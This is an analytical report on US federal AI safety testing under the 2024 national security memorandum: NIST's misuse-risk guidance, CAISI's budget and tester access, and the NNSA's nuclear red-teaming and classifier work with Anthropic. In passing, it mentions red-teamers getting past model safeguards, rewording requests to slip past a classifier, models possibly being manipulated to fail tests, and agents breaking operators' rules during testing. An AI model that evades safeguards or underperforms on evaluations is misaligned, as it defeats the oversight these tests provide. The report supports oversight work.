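The second draft came out on 15 January 2025, 83 days after the memorandum and five days before Trump took office. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists the changes, which drew on comments from more than 70 experts. The institute added appendices on test methods, chemical and biological misuse, and cyber misuse. It also adapted the advice for developers of open models and added suggestions for other businesses, such as cloud providers and app stores.

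The second draft of NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) cites clause 3.3(e)(ii) of the memorandum in its introduction, so the institute clearly meant the document as work on this task. The draft also cites the 2023 executive order and the National AI Initiative Act.

### What the draft tells developers to do

The guidelines deal with deliberate misuse, not accidents. Their seven objectives roughly follow a model from planning to public use.

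Before training a model, a developer should start by identifying the risks. It looks at similar models already in use and forecasts what its own model will be able to do. It then writes "threat profiles", each naming a type of attacker, the chain of tasks the attacker would have to complete, which of those tasks the model would help with, and the harm that could follow. The profile for a gang that attacks hospitals with ransomware, for instance, would run from finding a weak point in the network to collecting the ransom. The developer estimates how likely each kind of harm is and how bad it would be.

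The estimate should cover only the *marginal risk*, meaning the risk the model adds beyond that of tools people already have. This keeps developers from treating a model as dangerous for repeating textbook information. But the baseline includes existing AI models, so each model in a series could add a little risk and still look acceptable.

The second objective is to plan which safeguards each expected capability would need and what the developer will do if they turn out to be too weak. The third is to protect the model from theft, including by the developer's own staff. The institute was unusually firm about this. It said that if a model is safe only as long as nobody steals it, the developer should develop it only once its security is good enough, and should adjust or halt the work if the risk of theft rises.

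Testing is the fourth objective. The institute suggested starting with cheap automated tests and moving to more expensive, precise ones if the results are worrying or unclear. Testers should get the best performance out of the model by rewriting prompts, adding software or fine-tuning it, and then allow for attackers who might try harder. A red team should also try to get past the safeguards, and it should know at least as much about the model as an attacker would. If the team has less time or skill than an attacker, the developer can make its job easier, for example by splitting a complex task into pieces.

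According to the appendix on test methods, a model that fails at something experts consider much easier than the dangerous task very probably can't do the dangerous task either. Success at the easier task is much weaker evidence of danger, because the model may still be unable to do the harder one. Tests of easier tasks are therefore best for ruling danger out. To show that a model is dangerous, testers need something closer to the dangerous task, such as checking whether the model can help a person make a harmless biological agent with properties similar to those of a weapon.

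The fifth objective covers release. The developer weighs the risk that remains after safeguards against the risk it will tolerate, and may leave a "margin of safety" for attacks discovered later. It can delay the release, limit it to certain users, or offer the model through its own servers before publishing the weights. After release, the developer should watch for misuse, respond to incidents and protect outside researchers who report problems in good faith. The last objective is openness through regular public reports on the tests, their results and the safeguards.

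The draft sets no fixed level of risk at which a company should hold a model back, so two developers could follow every step carefully and reach opposite decisions about very similar models. That is probably unavoidable in voluntary guidance from an agency that doesn't regulate, but it means the draft helps companies organise a decision more than it helps them settle it.

### Coverage of the five topics

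The institute did well on content, covering four of the memorandum's five topics in substantial detail: measuring dangerous capabilities, developing safeguards, testing those safeguards, and managing risk throughout a model's life.

The appendix on chemical and biological misuse describes three kinds of attackers outside governments: an organised violent group with some funding, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. The institute advised developers to look especially at how a model could help less sophisticated attackers overcome barriers they couldn't otherwise overcome. RAND's *The White House's Big Vision of AI Safety* (2024), a research organisation's analysis of the memorandum, expressed the same concern about actors with few capabilities, such as terrorists. The institute also wrote that developers understand their models,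 while government agencies know more about who might attack and how, so agencies could supply threat profiles for the tests.

The institute gave less attention to the remaining topic, societal risks such as harassment and impersonation. It included nonconsensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material, and mentioned fraud, but it wrote no appendix on these harms like those on weapons and hacking. RAND left the topic out of its summary of the task, which suggests that readers in the security field didn't consider it central either.

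### No known final version

Comments on the second draft closed on 15 March 2025, which left the institute 38 days to finish the guidance. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) praised the draft as structured and pragmatic and welcomed its advice for businesses other than developers.

No final version is known to have followed, by the deadline or later. The second draft was still the version on NIST's news list in June 2026. *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024), a company blog post updated in March 2026, also calls the document a draft. The blog post is weak evidence by itself, but a final version would have been easy to notice, because NIST publishes its guidance for companies to use.

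The institute published its guidance as a draft three months before the deadline. That met the deadline if a draft counts as issued guidance, but "partly done" seems fairer, because the institute asked for comments on the text and described its advice in the appendix on chemical and biological risks as "initial considerations".

Because only a draft was available, agencies that released their own biological or chemical models could reasonably say that their duty to adopt the institute's guidance had never begun.

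NIST hasn't publicly explained why the draft stalled. The change of administration is an obvious possible reason, since Trump revoked one of its three stated foundations five days after the draft came out. The other two remained, so the institute could have finished the work if its leaders had wanted to.

The institute continued to write guidance. In October 2026, for example, NIST, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents break their operators' rules during training or testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. NIST attributed the document to Trump's AI Action Plan.

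### The benchmarks

The institute could have met the benchmark task by recommending existing tests in science, mathematics, code generation and general reasoning, but it is not publicly known to have done so.

The second draft of AI 800-1 comes closest to meeting the benchmark requirement among the documents published before the deadline. Its appendix on test methods mentions two public benchmarks, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and GPQA (very hard science questions), but only as examples of a type of test. The document also has a standard disclaimer that identifying a product or material does not imply that NIST recommends it. The appendix does describe "other methods" of assessment, which the memorandum allowed, but they are meant to measure the risk of misuse, not general ability in the four fields.

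The joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 are another possible set of benchmark recommendations. They describe methods that other testers could learn from, but running a benchmark is different from recommending it. The institute would have needed to say which of its tests it considered good enough for judging a model's general abilities.

On 30 January 2026, nine months after the deadline, the center published more relevant work, a draft called NIST AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes it as preliminary advice on testing language models and agents automatically. The draft covers how to choose benchmarks that fit a test's purpose, run them, and analyse and report the results. NIST wrote that the advice reflected the center's experience of testing frontier models with American developers. The announcement does not mention the 2024 memorandum.

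A companion report the next month covered the statistics of benchmark results. NIST's *New Report* describes the aim as making conclusions from such tests more statistically valid. The large margins of error in the o1 tests showed the need for this. Both documents help testers use benchmarks properly, but neither is a set of benchmarks for the four fields.

NIST later started a programme that grades models on test data their developers haven't seen, which should stop the models from remembering the answers. It began with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reported the launch on 27 July 2026. That was seven weeks after Trump rescinded the memorandum, so the programme can't count as compliance.

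There is no public evidence that the institute completed the benchmark task, but that does not prove it failed to. The clause told the institute to "develop or recommend" benchmarks but did not require it to publish them. It could have sent a list of recommended tests to the NSA and the Energy Department without announcing it. Unannounced delivery is less likely here than for a secret report, because most mathematics and coding benchmarks are public and a list of them would reveal very little.

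### The reports to the President

The institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation by July 2025, when the first report was due. The report does not appear in any known news coverage, and NIST is not known to have said whether the center sent it.

The center had material for a report, including the two joint tests of 2024. The largest gap in the public record of those tests is whether any finding led a company to change its model, and the report's required comments on fixes would fill it.

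The report also had to cover whether the testing methods were adequate. In the second draft of AI 800-1, the institute listed seven problems, including that it is hard to predict a model's capabilities or imitate a real attacker, and that success on one task may not carry over to another that looks similar. The institute also wrote that few techniques existed for checking whether safeguards would hold up in real conditions. A candid report from the center in July 2025 would probably have repeated much of this.

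Evidence of the report could still emerge. A member of Congress might ask about it at a hearing, a government watchdog might mention it in an audit, or the Commerce Department might release a copy under the Freedom of Information Act. Even a heavily redacted copy would prove that the report existed.

### Warnings about dangerous models

Neither the institute nor its successor is publicly known to have told a developer, under 3.3(e)(iv), that a model could significantly harm public safety. Anthropic and OpenAI received findings in 2024, but these were the ordinary feedback that the institute owed after any test. Nothing in the published results suggests that an agency had judged either company's model to be a significant danger.

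The Congressional Research Service reported that in 2026 the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, which might have involved such a warning. The suspension suggests someone in the government considered the model dangerous, but it is not publicly known whether the center delivered a warning or whether officials were acting under the memorandum.

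### What the lack of public evidence means

Not finding a document in the public record is good evidence that nobody wrote it only if it would normally have become public. Final guidance for developers almost certainly would have, but a report to the President could easily have stayed private.

Some invented numbers show how large the difference is. Suppose that, before looking for evidence, an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that the institute completed each task. If it had completed the guidance, there would be a 99% chance of finding it, but only a 10% chance of finding a completed report to the President. The observer then finds neither:

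Chance that final guidance exists = (0.5 × 0.01) / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5) ≈ 1%

Chance that the report exists = (0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5) ≈ 47%

The failed search is almost conclusive evidence that the institute did not deliver the guidance, but it is almost no evidence about whether it delivered the report. The observer should judge that from other evidence, such as how much the new administration cared about the memorandum's deadlines.

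A warning to a developer would be even harder to detect. The company would have commercial reasons to keep quiet, and the government might not want to publicize a dangerous capability before the company had dealt with it. There may also have been no danger to report.

Disclosure has probably become less likely since June 2026. Trump's new executive order on testing puts federal access to companies' models under confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. Those requirements can't explain why nothing appeared in 2025, but a report could have stayed private then because of the recipients named in the memorandum.

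| Task | Due | Public evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance for developers on five topics | 22 April 2025 | Second draft of 15 January 2025, strong on four topics; no known final version | Partly done |
| Benchmarks or other methods for general capabilities | 22 April 2025 | Two benchmarks named as examples; a draft on running benchmarks in January 2026 | No public evidence |
| First report to the President | 21 July 2025 | None known | No public evidence |
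| Second report to the President | Within a year of the first | None known; if the first was on time, the rescission came before this one was due | No public evidence |
| Warnings to developers about dangerous models | Whenever an agency found a significant danger | No known case, and no known finding that required one | No public evidence |

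## Did the institute have enough staff, money and access?

The institute had the resources to test some frontier models, but probably not to do everything the memorandum required. Congress gave it up to $10 million a year both before and after Biden signed the memorandum, so its budget did not grow with its tasks. Developers often removed safeguards for the testers, which helped a lot, but there is no public record of how long the tests usually lasted.

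### A flat budget

The institute's first money came from the spending bill for fiscal 2024, which ended in September 2024. The bill provided "up to $10 million", which Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, called a down payment in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding*. This was a ceiling, so NIST could spend less. NIST's overall budget fell by nearly 12% that year, according to FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response*. Two House members asked for another $10 million for the institute but did not get it.

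In July 2024 the institute received $10 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology projects across the government. This was a one-time payment, and NIST has to repay at least part of it. NIST has committed about $6.2 million of it, according to the fund's *Improving AI evaluations for a smarter future*.

| Fiscal year | From Congress | From the one-time fund |
|---|---|---|
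| 2024 | Up to $10 million | None |
| 2025 | $10 million | About $5 million |
| 2026 | Up to $10 million | About $5 million |
| 2027 | $27 million requested | None |

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated how the one-time money was split. The yearly figure of $10 million comes from FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Sullivan had asked Congress to fund the memorandum's requirements, but the institute's yearly allocation did not change. In fiscal 2026 it was less than a fifth of the $55 million that Congress set aside for NIST's AI research, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which House members asked for full funding of this work.

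The Trump administration then requested a large increase in funding. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* proposes adding $16 million to the center's existing $11 million, while cutting quantum research by 32% and biotechnology by 35%. By June 2026, the planned total was $28 million, according to Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026). NIST estimated that the center would publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 with the increase and four without it.

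### What the work would cost

IFP estimated that a limited version of the center would need $26 million a year and a fully equipped one $84 million. The limited version could run basic tests of new American and foreign models for the main risks, but would have little capacity to work with industry or other countries. IFP based its estimates on the tasks in Trump's AI Action Plan, which overlap heavily with those in the 2024 memorandum.

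The parts of the estimate that most closely match the memorandum are $24.6 million for developing tests and standards and $13.7 million for running tests and following progress in AI. Together they come to $38.3 million, about two and a half times the $15 million that IFP thought the center had in fiscal 2026. That total doesn't include the computing, contractors and support staff that IFP adds to its estimate.

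The estimate is rough. It uses the same salary for every employee, and it comes from IFP, which wants a bigger budget for the center. IFP also expects the cost of developing tests to fall after the first few years, because a finished test can run for many years without a major update. This seems optimistic, since testers need harder tasks once models can solve nearly all the old ones.

The institute met the memorandum's minimum requirements on $10 million a year by pursuing preliminary tests of two models and issuing some guidance. That budget looks too small for the much more expensive "enduring capability" to test frontier models for the whole government, because every new model needs another round of tests while the staff are still improving the existing tests.

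### A small staff

NIST's budget documents do not give a separate staff count for the institute. They list 93 positions for all of NIST's AI work in fiscal 2026, including the institute's. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overhead. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people if none of it went to extra computing or contractors, so the real number was probably lower.

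No reliable public count exists of how many people the institute lost in the federal departures and dismissals of early 2025. In fiscal 2025, NIST had 81 positions for AI work but the equivalent of 67 full-time staff. It also committed $38 million of the $51 million it had for AI that year. Departures could explain part of these gaps, but so could slow hiring or delayed contracts. The figures cover all of NIST's AI work, not only the institute's, but they suggest that money was not the only constraint.

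Kratsios, of the White House science office, told a House hearing in July 2026 that the government struggles to recruit experts in testing because they can easily earn more at private companies, FedScoop reported. He wanted the center to attract talented people for temporary "tours of duty". The fiscal 2027 request included 34 posts, with planned salaries of about $144,000 to $169,000 for the research, engineering and testing jobs. Two of the posts were for senior specialists in offensive hacking, but none had a title specific to biology or chemistry, so the center would presumably have kept relying on other agencies for much of that expertise.

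That help, which comes through the TRAINS Taskforce, adds to the center's capacity because the specialists' own agencies pay them. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, describes the center's own staff as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, who formerly led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended.

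A small staff, however skilled, can't examine many models at once. Testers have to read long records of a model's reasoning to see whether it solved a task, found a shortcut or failed because the question was faulty. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on testing AI agents, told the Associated Press that a model can reach the right answer and still make a huge mistake on the way. A staff shortage therefore affects the quality of the tests as well as their number.

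### The British comparison

The UK institute's budget was about eight times the American center's $10 million, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). In July 2026, Transformer put the ratio at almost six because it included one-time money, which raised the American figure to $15 million. Both ratios imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. Transformer also reported that the UK institute had more than three times as many staff.

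IFP calculated that the United States would spend $850 million a year on AI testing if it gave it the same share of its government budget as the UK does. That figure exaggerates the shortfall, because testing a model costs about the same in a large country as in a small one. The UK institute's actual budget is a better guide, and it is close to IFP's estimate for a fully equipped American center.

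British spending seems to have produced more visible results. According to Transformer, OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several weaknesses found by the UK institute and none found by the American center. The center's findings may have been secret, or it may have spent its time measuring dangerous abilities instead of attacking safeguards. Legal power can't explain the difference, because neither body can compel companies.

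### What the testers could see

The table lists the conditions that matter most for a test before release.

| Condition | What is publicly known about the US tests | Likely effect on results |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A "limited period" for each of the two tests published in 2024; no lengths for later tests | A short test misses some abilities |
| Final version | OpenAI's o1 arrived without some planned safeguards and had trouble using tools | Scores may be too low, and the final safeguards go untested |
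| Safeguards removed | Developers frequently reduced or removed them, NIST wrote in May 2026 | Capability scores become more accurate |
| Further training by the testers | No public evidence either way | Without it, scores may be too low |
| Details of training | No public evidence either way | Without them, testers may not notice that a model has seen the questions |

Testers cannot spend all their days of access on testing, because they also need time to set up the model, check their results and report to the company before the launch. The UK AI Security Institute has considered doing most of its work on a "proxy", an earlier model similar to the one the company will release. This would give testers more time, but they would have to show that the two models were similar enough, and there is no agreed way to measure that.

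Testing a model without its safeguards also has a drawback, because the results exaggerate how much an ordinary user could get from the public version. Testers who have the model both with and without safeguards can avoid this.

Information about training mostly helps testers spot scores that are too high because the model has already seen the questions. The UK institute also worries that someone could in future manipulate a model to fail particular tests, which would hide what it can do. Testers could detect this more easily if they could see how the company trained the model, or at least compare their scores with the company's own.

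### How a short test misses an ability

Suppose a model can carry out a particular attack in 5% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, it fails any one of them with a probability of 0.95, and the chance of seeing at least one success is:

10 attempts: 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

50 attempts: 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

The US institute allowed ten attempts per task in its 2024 hacking tests. A model could succeed at a task so rarely that all ten attempts would more likely than not fail, yet often enough that an attacker who could try fifty times would probably succeed. The tests could easily have missed such an ability on any single task.

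Poor access makes the problem worse by lowering the success rate. In the table, which uses invented numbers, trouble with tools halves the rate in the second row, and safeguards block four out of five attempts in the third.

| Test conditions | Success rate | Found in 10 attempts | Found in 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good access | 5% | 40% | 92% |
| Early version with tool trouble | 2.5% | 22% | 72% |
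| Safeguards switched on | 1% | 10% | 39% |

Testers learn about as much from fifty attempts with safeguards on as from ten with good access. A tester with little time can therefore learn more from being given a model without safeguards than from several extra days.

Testers are less likely to miss a general skill than a rare, specific ability that only one or two of their tasks cover. If a model had a 5% chance of solving each of 40 tasks on a single attempt, it would solve about 16 of them given ten attempts at each, and the testers could hardly overlook the skill.

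Extra attempts also help only if the failures are partly due to chance. If a tool is broken, the model will fail in fifty attempts just as it did in ten, and someone has to find the fault. With enough computing power, software can run many attempts at once, so they need not take long. Human work, such as reading the failures and trying a better approach, is harder to speed up, so a short test and a small staff limit it the most.

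### Dependence on developers' goodwill

The developer decides whether the government gets a model before release, when it gets it and in what form. Critics worry that this makes the tests too short and the testers too cautious. A tester who needs access to the developer's next model has a reason to soften an embarrassing finding or to avoid pressing for another week of testing.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that claims about AI safety still rely entirely on companies' own tests or on outside testers the companies choose. "Entirely" is too strong, because the center and the UK institute also test models and are not chosen by the companies. But the criticism partly applies to government tests too, since a company can decline them. The federation proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors, assign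 them to companies that opt in, and charge those companies fees. A participating company could not pick its own auditor, but companies could still choose not to take part.

The growth of private testing could also weaken the center's position. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted independent testing firms, but the companies can limit those firms' access. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked in the Associated Press report what role government testing plays if the largest companies are also encouraged to set up their own tests or hire someone to do it. A company that found the center's requests inconvenient could cite a private test instead.

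Part of this criticism has good answers. Developers frequently handed over models without safeguards, which a developer trying to hide a dangerous ability would be unlikely to do. Removing the safeguards also saves testers the time they would otherwise spend getting around them.

Repeated access also helps. The agreements cover a series of models, before and after release, so the testers can reuse their software, compare each model with the last one and continue work they had no time to finish. A company that refused access would also have to explain the change to an agency it had worked with for years. But for a model with public weights, testing after release can't replace testing beforehand.

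The results published in 2024 are some evidence that the two institutes were not too cautious. They reported how easily they got past the safeguards of Anthropic's upgraded Sonnet. Anthropic did not end its partnership with the US institute, and OpenAI let both institutes test o1 only weeks later. But this is one case, and the institutes published the result after the model had launched, too late to delay it.

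Developers have also said they value the work. When Microsoft signed its agreement in May 2026, its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, wrote that companies could not do tests tied to national security on their own, according to Cybersecurity Dive. She added that Microsoft would use what it learned in designing and testing its products. That promise was about future tests, so it doesn't show that earlier ones had helped. OpenAI asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, which is stronger evidence that it values the work if the support leads to tougher tests. But a company may prefer a well-funded voluntary tester to a regulator, so its support is weak evidence that the tests are demanding enough.

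These replies are more convincing on access than on time. Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, argued in the same Cybersecurity Dive report that the center needed to define and publish what it was testing for, not just which companies it was working with. The center could also publish how many days each test lasted, which version the testers had and whether the safeguards were on, without revealing its questions or a company's trade secrets. But in June 2026 the administration stopped the center from publishing its reports on models, according to Transformer.

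## Did the Energy Department build its nuclear, chemical and biological tests?

The Energy Department built at least part of its nuclear testing. Its nuclear weapons agency, the NNSA, spent about a year testing Anthropic's models in a secure setting and then helped the company build a filter for conversations about nuclear weapons. The test results are secret. There is much less evidence about the department's other nuclear tasks, and neither the roadmap nor the pilot project for classified chemical and biological tests is confirmed.

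### What only the Energy Department can judge

Only staff cleared to see Restricted Data, the protected information on nuclear weapons, can tell whether a model's answer comes close to it. The legal definition of Restricted Data doesn't depend on where the information came from. A model could therefore in principle produce some by combining published physics, even if it saw none in training, and its developer would probably not notice.

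The questions can be as sensitive as the answers. Asking what happens when one metal replaces another in a particular component, for example, reveals that the component matters. Grades can also reveal too much, because telling a company that its model got a question right confirms the model's answer to anyone who has read it. The questions, answers and grades therefore have to stay on a classified computer, and the company can learn only a rough result.

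Under its arrangement with Anthropic, the NNSA shares only "high-level metrics and guidance" with it, according to the company's May 2025 safety report for its Claude Opus 4 model. Anthropic does not publish the results. It runs no nuclear or radiological tests of its own, so it relies on the NNSA to tell it about these risks.

### Testing Claude in a top secret setting

The nuclear testing work began before the memorandum. Anthropic dates its formal partnership with the NNSA to February 2024, and red-teaming started that April with Claude 3 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). By November 2024, three weeks after Biden signed the memorandum, the NNSA was running a pilot programme that included tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The pilot was due to end in February 2025.

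Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top secret environment. It prepared Claude for government use through its existing cloud partnership with Amazon Web Services. The NNSA's specialists then tested whether someone could misuse the models, for example to develop a weapon. Wendin Smith, the NNSA official responsible for counterterrorism and counterproliferation, told Axios that the government needed to test for nuclear and radiological risks.

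Anthropic had released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, so the public had been using the model for months while the NNSA was still examining it. The memorandum allowed this because it did not require the Energy Department to test models before release. If the NNSA found a problem, Anthropic could still add a safeguard.

Anthropic did not disclose what the NNSA found, though it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests. The company later built a filter, which could have been a response to a serious weakness the NNSA found in Claude or a precaution against what later models might do.

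### The filter for nuclear conversations

Anthropic announced the filter, a classifier that sorts conversations into concerning and benign ones, in August 2025. Anthropic built it from the NNSA's list of warning signs, which was meant to separate talk of weapons development from ordinary questions about nuclear energy, medicine or policy.

The NNSA had to protect its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented prompts. Anthropic took examples from the NNSA and generated hundreds more, some harmful and some benign. The total was more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the scores to the NNSA, which checked them against the correct labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

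In this preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons and flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) pointed out that the classifier labelled the other 5.2% of harmful conversations benign.

These figures also reveal roughly what the test set contained. Since there were no false alarms, every mistake was a harmful prompt that the classifier missed. If *h* is the share of harmful prompts, then:

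0.052 × *h* = 1 − 0.962 = 0.038, so *h* ≈ 0.73

Almost three quarters of the prompts were therefore harmful. A set of 300 would contain about 220 harmful prompts and about 80 benign ones, and the classifier would have missed about 11 of the harmful ones.

Eighty benign prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of benign conversations would still have a 45% chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them (0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 0.45). That error rate could cause trouble in real use, where most people who mention nuclear subjects have harmless reasons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 out of 100,000 conversations about nuclear subjects concern weapons development. The classifier would catch about 95 of these and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about one in twelve flagged conversations would concern weapons development.

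Anthropic found false alarms when it tried the classifier on a portion of real conversations. During a period of news about nuclear weapons in the Middle East, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about current events. Anthropic's second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. Anthropic has not published an error rate for real conversations.

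The classifier also flagged harmful prompts from Anthropic's red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. This is useful evidence because they hadn't written the prompts to test the classifier, but Anthropic doesn't report how many they wrote or how many the classifier missed. It is also unclear from Anthropic's account whether the 94.8% came from new prompts or from ones already used to improve the classifier, which would inflate the score.

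A person who keeps rewording a dangerous request will probably get one version past a classifier that misses 5% of such requests. But the classifier would probably flag the earlier attempts, and Anthropic could investigate the account. The classifier is therefore more useful for spotting persistent misuse than for guaranteeing that Claude never gives a dangerous answer.

Gault (2025), in *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*, asked whether the plan would work. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, has a background in nuclear safety and considers Anthropic's promise "security theater", according to the institute. She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect.

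Khlaaf's argument is strong against the fear that Claude will recite secrets, but weaker against the fear that it could combine public facts or guide an amateur through them, which it could do without secret training data. The NNSA's red-teamers could directly check how close Claude came to protected information because they knew what to look for. Their results are secret, so outsiders can't use them to settle the argument.

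### How the work compares with the orders

The known work is much narrower than the permanent testing system the memorandum called for. It covers only one company's models, and that company had volunteered before the memorandum existed. In the table, "unconfirmed" means that the published accounts don't show whether the department did the task.

| Requirement | Public evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
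| Computers for classified tests | The NNSA tested Claude in a top secret environment | Done for one company's models |
| Automated tests, updated regularly | The NNSA gives Anthropic "metrics", which may or may not come from automated tests | Unconfirmed |
| An interface for human red-teaming | NNSA staff red-teamed Claude for about a year | Done in substance |
| Quick, secure transfer of models | Anthropic prepared Claude through its partnership with Amazon | Partly done |
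| Tests after fine-tuning, where appropriate | Anthropic's accounts do not mention any | Unconfirmed |
| First evaluation of a frontier model by 22 April 2025 | The pilot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet was due to end in February 2025 | Probably done |
| Evaluation within 30 days of receiving the model | No dates for individual evaluations | Unconfirmed |
| First yearly assessment to the President by 21 July 2025 | Anthropic's accounts do not mention one | Unconfirmed |

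The NNSA could have met the 30-day limit even though the pilot lasted longer. The White House text required the department to complete "initial evaluations" in that time, so the NNSA could have finished a first round of tests and then continued red-teaming for months. The limit was presumably meant to make testing fast enough to be useful before a release. The pilot used models that were already public, so it gives outsiders little evidence of whether the NNSA could work at that speed.

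The requirement for transferring models is only partly met, because Anthropic already had a cloud partner suited to government work. The memorandum called for technical and legal arrangements that would also work for a company without such a partner, or for a model that the NNSA had downloaded itself. Omitting fine-tuning is easier to excuse, since the department had to do it only "as appropriate". But without it, the NNSA could have underestimated what an open-weight model would do after an attacker had trained it on nuclear engineering texts.

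The yearly assessment, like the institute's own report to the President, could easily have stayed secret. Anthropic's classifier could count as the kind of corrective action the assessment had to consider, but the company described the classifier as a joint project and did not mention a recommendation to the President.

### Other developers and other kinds of testing

It is not clear how far the NNSA extended this work to other companies. By May 2026, NIST's agreements with developers supported classified testing, which gave other companies a route to nuclear tests. But the agreements don't show which of those companies' models, if any, the NNSA tested.

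Anthropic planned to share its approach to building the classifier through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI companies, so that other companies could build similar filters with the NNSA. A company could copy the general method without revealing its models to the government, but it would still need the NNSA's help to list the warning signs and check the labels.

Several of the department's other AI projects are easy to confuse with this testing. For example, Anthropic describes its part in the Genesis Mission as support for scientific discovery. That work and the Los Alamos plans for OpenAI's models might make it easier to move models into the laboratories, but neither is safety testing.

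Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the department's cybersecurity office did build the Mjölnir AI Testbed, which they announced in spring 2026. Electricity companies, equipment suppliers and researchers can upload an AI model and measure how easily an attacker could manipulate it or extract information from it, according to FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*. This helps grid operators choose models that are hard to attack. The testbed doesn't count toward the memorandum's nuclear tests, because those were meant for models that help an attacker.

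### The order to stop working with Anthropic

On 27 February 2026 Trump directed the government to stop working with Anthropic and gave agencies six months to phase out its products, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Trump directs U.S. agencies to toss Anthropic's AI*. The order followed the company's dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

The following week, an NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology" (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). The statement did not separate safety testing from other uses. Trump's order was broad enough to threaten the NNSA's tests, which depended on Anthropic's cooperation, although an agency can stop buying a product and still test it for danger.

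It is unconfirmed whether the NNSA continued its nuclear tests of Claude. The Commerce Department's testing partnership with Anthropic was still running in May, so the order did not end all government testing of Claude. Ending the nuclear tests would have hurt Anthropic more than the Energy Department. The department could still have met its obligations under the memorandum by testing another company's models, but Anthropic had no nuclear tests of its own, at least when it released Claude Opus 4.

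### The chemical and biological roadmap and pilot

It is unconfirmed whether the agencies completed the joint roadmap for classified chemical and biological tests, due on 22 May 2025, or whether the Energy Department set up its pilot project, due on 21 July. The published accounts of the NNSA's work with Anthropic mention neither, but they are about nuclear risk. The memorandum required the agencies to share the roadmap only with the national security adviser, and they could have set up the pilot in a secure laboratory without announcing it.

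Such tests could have helped companies interpret results they were already finding. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 report describes a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. People with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average, while those who also had Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic had decided beforehand that a ratio of up to 2.8 was acceptable and that 5 or more would mean significant additional risk. Every participant's plan had critical failures, but the result was close enough to the limit that Anthropic couldn't rule out the need for stronger safeguards.

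The consulting firm Deloitte graded those plans using a detailed list of the steps involved. Government specialists with access to classified information about real weapons programmes might have weighted the steps differently. Anthropic was unsure how much hands-on laboratory skill matters compared with written knowledge. If past weapons programmes failed mainly because they lacked that skill, a model that writes good plans would be less dangerous than the trial suggests. A classified test could have used evidence from those programmes, though there were few of them and their experience may not apply to someone with modern equipment.

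Chemical weapons received less attention, and neither of the US institute's joint reports from 2024 included a chemistry test. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own for Claude Opus 4 and instead used analysis from the US and UK institutes. This shows that the US institute was doing some work on chemical risk by May 2025, but not whether the analysis used classified information.

The center later took part in biological testing too. The table of contents of a later Anthropic safety report lists red-teaming with CAISI among the biological results, under the company's second, higher level of concern. That level concerns whether a model could help moderately funded state programmes, and secret knowledge of such programmes would be especially valuable in assessing this.

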